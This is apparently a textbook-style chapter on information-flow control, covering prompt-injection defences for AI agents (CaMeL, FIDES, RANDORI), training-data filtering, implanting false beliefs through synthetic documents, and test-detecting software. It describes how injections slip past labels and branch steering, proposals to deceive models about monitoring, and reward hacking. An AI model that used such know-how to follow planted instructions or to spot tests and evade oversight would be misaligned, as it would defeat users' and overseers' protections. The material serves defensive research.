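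The same mathematics can protect both confidentiality and integrity. *SPA* (2026) uses these terms in applying flow control to AI agents. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data from reaching unauthorised people, and integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require reliable data.

Information can flow from one variable to another without being copied. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program runs the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0". Anyone who reads b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the instruction left b unchanged. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*, and a system that labels only copied data will miss it. Denning and Denning later showed, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, how a compiler could analyse a program before it runs and prove that its public results don't depend on confidential inputs.

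### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition of what such tracking should achieve. Under *non-interference*, changing a forbidden input must not change the protected output. If x stands for the permitted inputs, s for the forbidden one and f for the protected output, then

f(x, s) = f(x, s′)

for every x and every pair of values s and s′. Someone who already knows x learns zero bits about s from the output. If the system behaves randomly, the probability of each output must stay the same when s changes.

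A lender's program that never receives an applicant's race satisfies this definition for the race field, even if it uses grocery records that act as a proxy for race. Non-interference covers how information flows through the computer, not correlations in the world, so whoever assigns the labels has to decide whether the grocery records need a label too.

### Agents that read untrusted text

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that read email, search files or make payments. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone puts instructions in text that a language model should treat as data, so that the model follows them.

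*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) attributes prompt injection to the fact that models receive the user's request and untrusted text as one stream, with no known reliable way to make them follow instructions in only one part of it. Developers can train models to resist injections or filter the text first, but attackers can adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites experiments in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against injections and related attacks. Willison argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is inadequate because an attacker will look for the other 1%.

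Flow control assumes that the model may follow anything it reads, so every response has to carry the combined labels of everything in the conversation. One untrusted email therefore makes all the agent's later decisions untrusted, and the agent can no longer do much.

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A *privileged* model plans the task and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. That text goes to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answer by name, as in "send summary 1 to the user", without reading it.

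Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this design in 2025 with CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records the source and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule that uses these labels to allow or refuse the call. The labels are needed because, although separating the models protects the plan, an injection could still make the quarantined model return a wrong value for it, such as the wrong email address.

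### Sending a file

Suppose Maria asks an agent to send Bob the file he requests in his latest email. The agent may send a file only if the address comes from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to read the file. The privileged model writes the plan from Maria's request alone, and the interpreter adds the labels as it runs the plan.

| Step | Result | Source | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
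| Read Bob's latest email | text of the email | untrusted | Maria, Bob |
| Ask the quarantined model which file he wants | "budget" | untrusted | Maria, Bob |
| Fetch the file with that name | the budget file | untrusted | Maria, Bob |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | an address | untrusted | Maria, Bob |
| Send the file to that address | stopped | | |

The file store lists Maria, Bob and Priya as readers of the budget file. But the result of the third step also depends on the email, which only Maria and Bob may read, so the interpreter keeps only the readers on both lists. The interpreter also marks the file as untrusted because it was selected using an untrusted name.

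The interpreter stops the last step because the address came from the email. The address may well be correct, so the agent can ask Maria to approve it. If the plan had taken Bob's address from Maria's contacts, the agent would have sent the file without asking her. If the email had named a salary file that only Maria and the payroll office may read, the second rule would have stopped the agent from sending it, even to the address in Maria's contacts.

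### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar labels but plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model's later decisions remain trusted because it hasn't read the data.

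Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden data, such as whether an email proposes a meeting when the user wants a calendar entry for each one. FIDES can put the question to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. The answer carries at most 1 bit, and a rule can treat that as safe enough to act on. A single bit can still do harm if it determines whether an invoice is paid, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases.

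### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They ran the tasks first without attacks and then with injections planted in the data. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks, and the number of successful injections after they removed cases that AgentDojo scored incorrectly. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

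| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, full protection reduced task completion from 84% to 50%. The ordinary agent with checks averaged 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the completion lost to the checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. FIDES also takes extra turns to query the quarantined model, which adds time and expense.

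*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original AgentDojo result as nearly all attacks eliminated at comparable task performance. Later reruns by other groups found a larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a newer system that lets the model choose each step as it works, completed 59, and few attacks on it succeeded. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With its rules switched on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models. With the rules off, it completed 32 with one model and 34 with the other.

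Part of this loss comes from the models rather than the rules. CaMeL requires a model to write a complete working program before it has seen any data. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL stayed safe but didn't finish the user's task, and 4,706 of them contained at most two tool calls. The model in these runs, MiniMax-M2.7, often stopped before completing the program. An agent that does very little is hard to attack, so a low rate of successful attacks means little unless the agent also completes its tasks.

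CaMeL lowers task completion less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, without its rules, so that only the separation of plan and data remained. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task.

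### A guarantee for any model

The interpreter in Maria's example doesn't need to detect the injection. The privileged model has already written the plan, so the email can't add a step to it. The quarantined model can return a false address, but the address will still carry an untrusted label. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as treating the model as a black box, much as a shield treats a learning controller. The guarantee depends on the interpreter, the labels, the rules and the user's request rather than on the model.

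Researchers have since turned this argument into formal proofs. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and proved a form of non-interference for every program in it, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. A computer checked the proof, which also covers the interpreter that runs the agents. The proof accounts for the model's randomness, but not for what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

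Full non-interference is too strict for many agents. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that shares its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting. The user's calendar is private and affects what outsiders see, so the assistant can't do this task without violating non-interference. For similar reasons, Costa and colleagues use a weaker property in FIDES. It blocks the direct transfer of secrets, but an observer might still infer something about them from the order of the agent's tool calls.

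Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and rules but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if outsiders can't use injections to learn anything they couldn't also learn from the imaginary one. It can still meet this definition if an injection extracts the user's free times, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained them too. It doesn't meet the definition if an injection extracts a password reset code, because the imaginary agent wouldn't have revealed it.

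Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently given up every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, at a time that doesn't depend on the secrets, and that an observer sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The restriction is severe, since an agent that gives up its email tool can't reply to the email it has just read.

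### Errors in labels and rules

The guarantee covers only the flows that the system tracks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses some implicit flows of the kind Denning described, because it updates a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. They also found that CaMeL restarts failed programs from outside the part that tracks labels, so whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal 1 bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Their own agent, RANDORI, gets its program working on made-up data before running it on the real data.

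A rule can also miss part of what it is meant to cover. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check on recipients that looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". The fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check didn't examine any of them. Labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues labeled an email's readers as its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely.

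Labels can get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied teams in which each agent had its own CaMeL protection. When a coordinating agent put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to a second agent, the second agent treated everything in those instructions as trusted. Their repair splits each message into instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and never with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, but the researchers caution that these were fixed attacks and that adaptive ones have succeeded against every leading model tested.

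*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan in advance and sends any that break a rule back to the model for repair. It simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan, and it can't compensate for missing rules.

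### Wrong answers on permitted routes

Flow control doesn't ensure that the permitted data is accurate. If Maria asks for a summary of her email, an injection can make the quarantined model leave something out, and the agent will deliver the incomplete summary to the right person. In Maria's other task, the email could name the wrong file, and the rules would let that file through as long as Bob was allowed to read it.

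Untrusted data can also choose among the steps that a plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering* and studies it in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so its plan needs branches for whatever might appear, such as a pop-up window or a failed login. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Misleading content on a web page couldn't add a branch, but it could determine which existing branch the agent took. The best of these agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected ones.

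Rules help less with clicks than with email. A rule can require a trusted recipient because the email tool has a field for one. A click specifies only a position on the screen, so the same click might close a window or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as another check, but neither method gives a guarantee.

### When untrusted data has to guide the action

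Some users want the agent to do what a document says. Several AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill or letter and carry out the payment or change described there. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design, because reading the document makes the agent's next decision untrusted.

RANDORI allows exceptions, which Garby and colleagues call *endorsements*. Before it receives any real data, the privileged model can mark a particular use of untrusted data as acceptable for the task. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 banking runs with endorsements and 30 without. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs with endorsements allowed. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. An honest payment instruction and a dishonest one get the same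 label when they arrive in the same untrusted file.

The agent could ask the user instead, but people who see many of these requests tend to approve them without reading. Willison is wary of any system that requires ordinary users to think about security rules, and notes that even a well-known security researcher fell for a fraudulent email when tired. If the agent asked about every unfamiliar address, Maria might start approving out of habit, and the rule would then stop very little.

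The wording of the request also matters. Dongol compares an agent that asks permission to send its next email with one that asks permission to send a particular text. If Maria approves the next email, an injection can use her approval to send something else. If she approves a particular text, only that text can be sent, although an observer who can time the message might still learn whether a piece of private data matches it. Approving exact text protects Maria better, but she has to read every message before it is sent.

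## Shaping what language models are taught and shown

CaMeL and FIDES restrict what happens around a trained model. Developers can also manage a model's inputs earlier, by choosing its training text.

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called *parameters*, and large models have billions of them. During *pretraining*, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions more accurate on an enormous collection of text. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on smaller collections chosen for a particular purpose. Once people are using the model, its parameters normally stay fixed and its answers depend on its *context*, which contains the user's request, the operator's instructions and any documents a search has found.

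A language model trained on data D and given context o outputs π_D(o). Changing o changes only the model's input, like putting the lamp beside the thermostat. Changing D is a border case between managing a subject's inputs and rebuilding it, because the developer supplies only text, but that text changes the policy π_D. The developer has less control over the result than someone rewriting a program would, because the training procedure determines what the model learns from the text.

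### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers often try to prevent dangerous uses by training a finished model to refuse certain requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, so anyone who can download its parameters can usually recover it with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data to keep the model from learning this knowledge. They measured the effect with fairly harmless questions about the surrounding science.

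The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for technical terms on a list and passes it to the second if it contains at least two. About 92% of documents never reached the second stage, which reduced the computation needed. There, a small language model trained to recognise the subject checks the remaining documents and keeps those that use the terms in harmless contexts. This stage took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two listed terms, or 8% to 9% of the collection.

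O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. The filtered models did as well as the others on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the removed subject, they did no better than chance when they rated each possible answer separately. Multiple-choice tests were harder to interpret because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

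The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject.

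O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone equipped to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 preparing the research datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used.

### Supplying the missing information in context

Filtering D does not control o. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone given a summary of the relevant scientific paper. With the summary in their context, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered ones. A search tool is therefore an unmanaged channel for a model trained on filtered data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, also notes that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still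 acquire it through online retrieval.

This gap may not be very worrying, because if a model can find the information with a search tool, so can its user, and the model adds less danger. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for the gap, because a company could connect a filtered model to a specialist database only when serving users it trusts. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using dangerous text in their context, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text.

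Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other groups removed toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole biography of a chemist, even if only one paragraph describes a drug. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge, such as biology. This is difficult because the forbidden material overlaps with the permitted material, as with proxies in lending.

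The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model with only about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead of tokens, it needed about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, but even the largest was small compared with commercial systems, so the trend may not continue at that scale.

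A filter limits what a model learns but doesn't determine how it responds to questions about the missing subject. The model might refuse, state that it lacks the information, or make up an answer. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' answers to medical questions varied considerably. Further training can reduce this variation. The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though recognising which questions to refuse might seem to require some medical knowledge.

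Commercial filtering can be much broader than the filtering in these experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training a model called Beam. It leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

### Adding documents to implant a belief

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the removed subject, but this did little to protect the models and often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents increased the models' attention to biological concepts, which improved their guesses, and that documents altered one by one did not form a coherent false account.

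Developers can try to supply such a picture through *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the same claim as true, and the developer fine-tunes another model on them. Researchers say the second model "believes" the claim if it behaves as though the claim were true.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. Some claims concerned events just before or after the end of the model's training data. Others were subtle technical errors, and the rest were absurd, such as a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. For each claim, the researchers first described a world in which it was true, because the claim alone left too many of its consequences unspecified. Saying that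 gravity weakens faster with distance, for example, doesn't establish whether a year is still the same length. They then trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of 350 °F (177 °C). The researchers asked the model to write software for an oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. For comparison, they tried putting a persuasive description in the prompt and editing the model's parameters directly.

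| Method | How the claim reaches the model | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive prompt | in its context | usually | often not |
| Direct edit | as changes to its parameters | rarely | rarely |
| Synthetic documents | in its training data | usually | usually, unless absurd |

Teaching the model through text changed it more thoroughly than directly editing its parameters did. The comparison is slightly unfair to direct editing, though, because that method changes single facts and the researchers had to split each description into many facts to use it.

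Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect whether a model is processing a true or false statement. Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true, even those that came from a prompt and that the model would abandon when challenged. A classification of "true" is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief.

A stricter test used probes trained on other implanted claims, both true and false. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events just before. Even when a probe identifies a false claim, this does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that style.

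Implanted claims were least robust when they were absurd. The model implanted with a wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Its behaviour therefore depended on the question as well as the implanted claim.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Implanting beliefs this way requires a new round of training for each set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model once so that it would believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many claims, with each document's claim between the markers, and then tested it with new claims.

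Their measure, the *belief rate*, is the share of answers that rely on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in claims added about 0.1. These tests used new claims from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower for claims from other sources.

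Beliefs from the new method were weaker than those from training on a single claim, especially when a user twice told the model it was wrong. But the new method preserved most of the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones, which got worse in models trained on a single false claim.

This method uses both kinds of input, since training teaches the model how to treat the markers and the prompt later supplies the claim. Anyone who can write between the markers can therefore change what the model treats as true, which would be dangerous in an agent that reads untrusted text. Sutradhar and Roger present the method as a tool for research, not for models in public use.

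### False beliefs as a safety measure

In *Deluding AIs* (2025), Owain Evans suggests several reasons to give AI systems false beliefs. These include making a model wrong about how to build weapons, so that it can't help anyone build them, and convincing it that nobody monitors its written reasoning, so that it reasons openly and reveals its plans. A developer could instead convince the model that a powerful AI watches everything it does, to discourage it from carrying out those plans.

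Evans also doubts that the idea will work reliably. It is hard to predict what else a model will conclude from a false belief. The model might also detect that the belief contradicts other things it has learned, or that the supporting documents look fake. A monitor can spot this and stop the model if the model needs long written reasoning to get there, but otherwise the deception may fail without anyone noticing. Evans thought in March 2025 that models struggled to take more than about two reasoning steps without writing them down, but that limit may not hold for later models.

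Slocum and colleagues found that longer written reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken implanted beliefs in a 32-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging for Evans's proposal, but the test covered only six isolated facts about the world, whereas the proposal depends mostly on beliefs about the model's own situation, including whether someone is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger tried such claims in preliminary safety tests, and their special markers did not clearly work better than an ordinary prompt. They also could not tell whether a model that changed its behaviour believed the claim or was only acting as if it were true.

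### The cost to trust

Critics object that implanting false beliefs in a model undermines its trust in its developers. Models already encounter many falsehoods on web pages and in users' messages, but fine-tuning is one of the closest things a developer has to telling a model something directly. A model that learns its developers lie through fine-tuning has reason to doubt everything else they teach it. Developers might later want it to believe a promise, such as a reward for revealing that its aims differ from theirs. Some critics also think that lying to a model is wrong in itself.

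Supporters reply that developers could disclose the practice without identifying the false claims. A virology lecturer, for example, might announce on the first day that the course contains some deliberate errors to hinder anyone hoping to misuse it. Students could still trust the lecturer about other subjects. Disclosure would satisfy part of the definition of commitment in Bayesian persuasion, because the developer would be honest about the rule even though some of the messages were false. Critics answer that the model would learn from the announcement itself that its most trusted source is unreliable.

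The reply works better for some of Evans's uses than for others. Telling a model that some of its weapons knowledge is false does little to weaken the safeguard, because the model still can't tell which parts to use. But a model told that its developers plant false beliefs about monitoring has good reason to doubt that nobody is watching. Current models may not draw that conclusion. When Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, the models' belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly.

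Supporters also propose deceiving only research models, which run in small numbers, and staying honest with models in public use. But a realistic experiment has to resemble public use, so a model in public use may suspect it is in an experiment. Laboratories already tell models many false things in tests, which makes this separation harder to maintain.

The objection applies only to synthetic documents with false content. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on synthetic documents that agree with its constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. It reports that these documents, along with example answers and reinforcement learning, reduced bad behaviour in test situations unlike those in training. But developers can't assume that a document affects only what a model knows. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that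 documents merely discussing a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring could make the model do this more or less often.

### Choosing what agents see

A regulator can also choose which true facts to put in a model's context, without changing its training. *Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language-model agents playing repeated *prisoner's dilemmas*. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player scores more in a round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

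The agents play against their neighbours in a random network. A separate program, the governor, controls how much history each agent sees before each game. It can show only the last game between the two players, or add either the two players' overall records or the record of the agent and its neighbours. Reinforcement learning trains the governor to raise the players' total payoff, but it can't change the payoffs, the network or the agents' moves.

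The researchers first tested how the agents responded to different histories. These figures, and those for the full experiment, come from the 2024 preprint.

| Last game | Longer record shown | Agents that cooperated next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | none | 100% |
| Both cooperated | "rarely" cooperative | 0% |
| Both cooperated | "sometimes" cooperative | 87% |
| One cooperated, one defected | none | 0% |
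| Both defected | none | 49% |

After mutual cooperation, the governor can move an agent from certain cooperation to certain defection by adding one fact to its prompt. After mutual defection, an agent shown only the last game chooses its next move almost at random, with close to 1 bit of entropy. If two such agents choose independently, both will cooperate about 24% of the time, and they will then keep cooperating as long as they are shown only the last game. This helps explain why cooperation can spread even when agents see only their last game.

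In the full experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the governor with three fixed rules over 20 steps, averaging the results of ten runs.

| Information shown | Average cooperation | Final cooperation | Final total payoff per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by the governor | 88% | 100% | 6.00 |
| Last game and neighbourhood record | 76% | 88% | 5.58 |
| Last game only | 62% | 80% | 5.28 |
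| Last game and both players' records | 11% | 4% | 2.16 |

Disclosing the players' own records nearly eliminated cooperation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer memory makes agents less forgiving. An agent that defects early gets a bad record, its partners respond by defecting, and their records get worse too. Disclosing more can therefore do more harm than disclosing less, even when all the information is true.

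The experiment is small and covers only one game and one type of network. It compares the governor only with rules that always show the same kind of information, so a simple rule written by hand, such as showing the neighbourhood record only when it is good, might do just as well. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, found something similar in a simulation of where to assign scarce human reviewers: an understandable priority rule derived from the best adaptive policy kept essentially all of that policy's advantage.

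The agents were also sensitive to wording. Changing the opening prompt raised their initial cooperation from zero to about half. When the prompts gave cooperation rates as percentages, the agents treated figures such as 70% as strict cut-offs, so the researchers switched to "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". A governor trained on one model and one set of phrases may therefore work poorly with a different model or different wording.

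Regulators also do not always want agents to cooperate. Heydari points out that agents can coordinate in ways that raise their owners' profits and leave consumers worse off, as the pricing programs did. The governor's influence also depends on controlling the agents' information. These agents learn about earlier games from their prompts, so the governor can erase a bad record by leaving it out. An agent that had its own memory or could ask its neighbours would still have the record.

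## When the subject recognises, learns or evolves around the signal

The agents in that experiment responded to their prompts by the same rule throughout. An *adaptive subject* changes its policy with experience, through learning, redesign or evolution, and the regulator's signals are part of that experience. A signal that works at first can therefore stop working because the regulator keeps using it.

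### When a cue is worth following

Suppose a subject repeatedly meets the same cue, and a share p of the cues is genuine. Responding to a genuine cue gains b, responding to a false one costs c, and ignoring a cue gains nothing. A subject that follows every cue gains pb − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when

p > c/(b + c).

If b is 10 and c is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so a cue can be false nine times out of ten and still be worth following. But every false cue that a regulator adds lowers p, and once p falls below the threshold, a subject would do better to ignore the cue.

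Subjects that can tell some false cues from genuine ones gain an advantage well before that. The table gives the average gain per cue if some detail accompanies 80% of genuine cues and 10% of false ones.

| Share of cues that are genuine | Follow every cue | Follow only cues with the detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.50 | 3.95 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| 5% | −0.45 | 0.31 |

When half the cues are genuine, the selective subject does worse than one that follows every cue, because it misses some of the genuine ones. It does better once the genuine share falls below about 31%. At 20%, the false cues still work on every subject that follows all cues, but selective subjects already have an advantage.

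The subject can evolve around the signal without calculating any of this. In a flask of bacteria with IPTG, cells that make less of the useless enzymes grow faster and leave more descendants.

### Mating disruption

Many female moths attract males by releasing a sex pheromone, a blend of chemicals that the males follow upwind. Growers can hang dispensers of synthetic pheromone among their crops to keep males from finding females, a method called *mating disruption*. *Biological Control of a Phytosanitary Pest (Thaumatotibia leucotreta)* describes two ways it works. In competitive disruption, males follow false trails to the dispensers. In non-competitive disruption, the synthetic pheromone dulls the males' sense of smell or hides the females' trails. Which one occurs depends partly on the species. According to *Potential of an Attractive High-Rate Navel Orangeworm Pheromone Dispenser*, male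 codling moths can still follow a female's trail after exposure to a very high dose of pheromone, so dispensers have to compete with the females.

If a field contains F females and D dispensers, all equally attractive, a fraction F/(F + D) of the trails lead to a female. With 900 dispensers, that is one trail in ten when there are 100 females and half the trails when there are 900. Competitive disruption therefore works best before a pest becomes common.

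Dispensers give useful but far from complete control in the field. In South African navel orange orchards, they cut the false codling moth's infestation of fruit by 55% in an orchard with many moths and by 75% in another comparison. In Korean chestnut orchards, *Pheromone-Based Mating Disruption of Conogethes punctiferalis* (2024) found that traps consistently caught fewer males, but damage to the nuts fell less than expected, probably because moths moved in from other host plants. Females that mate elsewhere and then fly into the orchard are an unmanaged channel, since the dispensers affect only nearby males.

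### Resistance in the smaller tea tortrix

A male moth that ignored pheromone completely would leave no offspring, but false trails can favour males that distinguish dispensers from females, if the two differ. The smaller tea tortrix, a moth whose caterpillars damage tea, has a pheromone with four components. The commercial disruptant used against it in Japanese tea fields contained only one of them, (Z)-11-tetradecenyl acetate (Z11).

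Growers at Shimada, in Shizuoka Prefecture, used this product every year from 1983. Mochizuki, Fukumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Resistance to a mating disruptant composed of (Z)-11-tetradecenyl acetate*, reported that it reduced the number of males caught in pheromone traps by 96% in 1986 but by less than 50% between 1996 and 1998. To check whether the product itself had deteriorated, they also tried it in tea fields where nobody had used it before. It still cut catches there by more than 99%, which strongly suggests that the moths at Shimada had changed.

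Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2008), in *Sex pheromone communication from a population resistant to mating disruptant*, found that the population had become resistant by changing its pheromone blend. Ordinary females carried 39.9 nanograms of the pheromone's main component, Z9, and 15.1 nanograms of Z11. Resistant females carried almost the same amount of Z9 but three times as much Z11. The males had changed to match, and were most attracted to a lure that was 60% Z11.

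The resistant males also came to a lure containing only Z9, which normally attracts none, but only in a field treated with the disruptant. Mochizuki and colleagues suggest that these males used the Z11 in the air as part of the blend and followed the Z9 trail to its source. If so, the dispensers supplied part of the signal that the growers wanted to hide.

Tabata, Noguchi and colleagues (2007) bred moths from Shimada in the laboratory for still greater resistance, as reported in *Behavioral response to sex pheromone-component blends in the mating disruption-resistant strain*. In the resulting strain, 72% of males responded to a blend with no Z11, which ordinary males need. So did 13–15% of the males from crosses with ordinary moths, and 29–38% of those from crossing these hybrids back to the resistant strain. The researchers consider this consistent with a single gene, but the fit is rough,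 since a single gene would predict about 43% for the last group. One drawback of resistance was that resistant males responded less than ordinary ones to low concentrations of pheromone.

Researchers restored control at Shimada with a more complete false cue, a disruptant containing all four components in the proportions that ordinary females produce. It reduced trap catches by 99%, and the next generation had fewer larvae. Males could no longer use a trail of Z9 to tell a female from a dispenser. These results cover a short period, though, and the original product also worked well for at least its first four years.

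Such resistance seems to be rare. *Latest Developments in Insect Sex Pheromone Research* found only a few reports of it. One concerns the pink bollworm, a cotton pest. Females in the Californian desert emitted 20% more pheromone in 1984 and 1985 than in the previous two years. Continuous disruption may have favoured such females, but the proportions in their blend showed no sign of resistance. The review also reports the argument that resistance is unlikely because synthetic pheromone doesn't kill insects. The tea tortrix is evidence against this argument, and disruption can select for resistance without killing because males that never mate leave no descendants.

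### How Volkswagen's software identified a test

An engineer who knows how a regulator conducts its tests can write a program to tell a test from normal use, without the trial and error that evolution needed to find a difference between dispensers and females.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which harm health. Feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but creates more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. According to a New York State complaint, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the company needed it to last 120,000.

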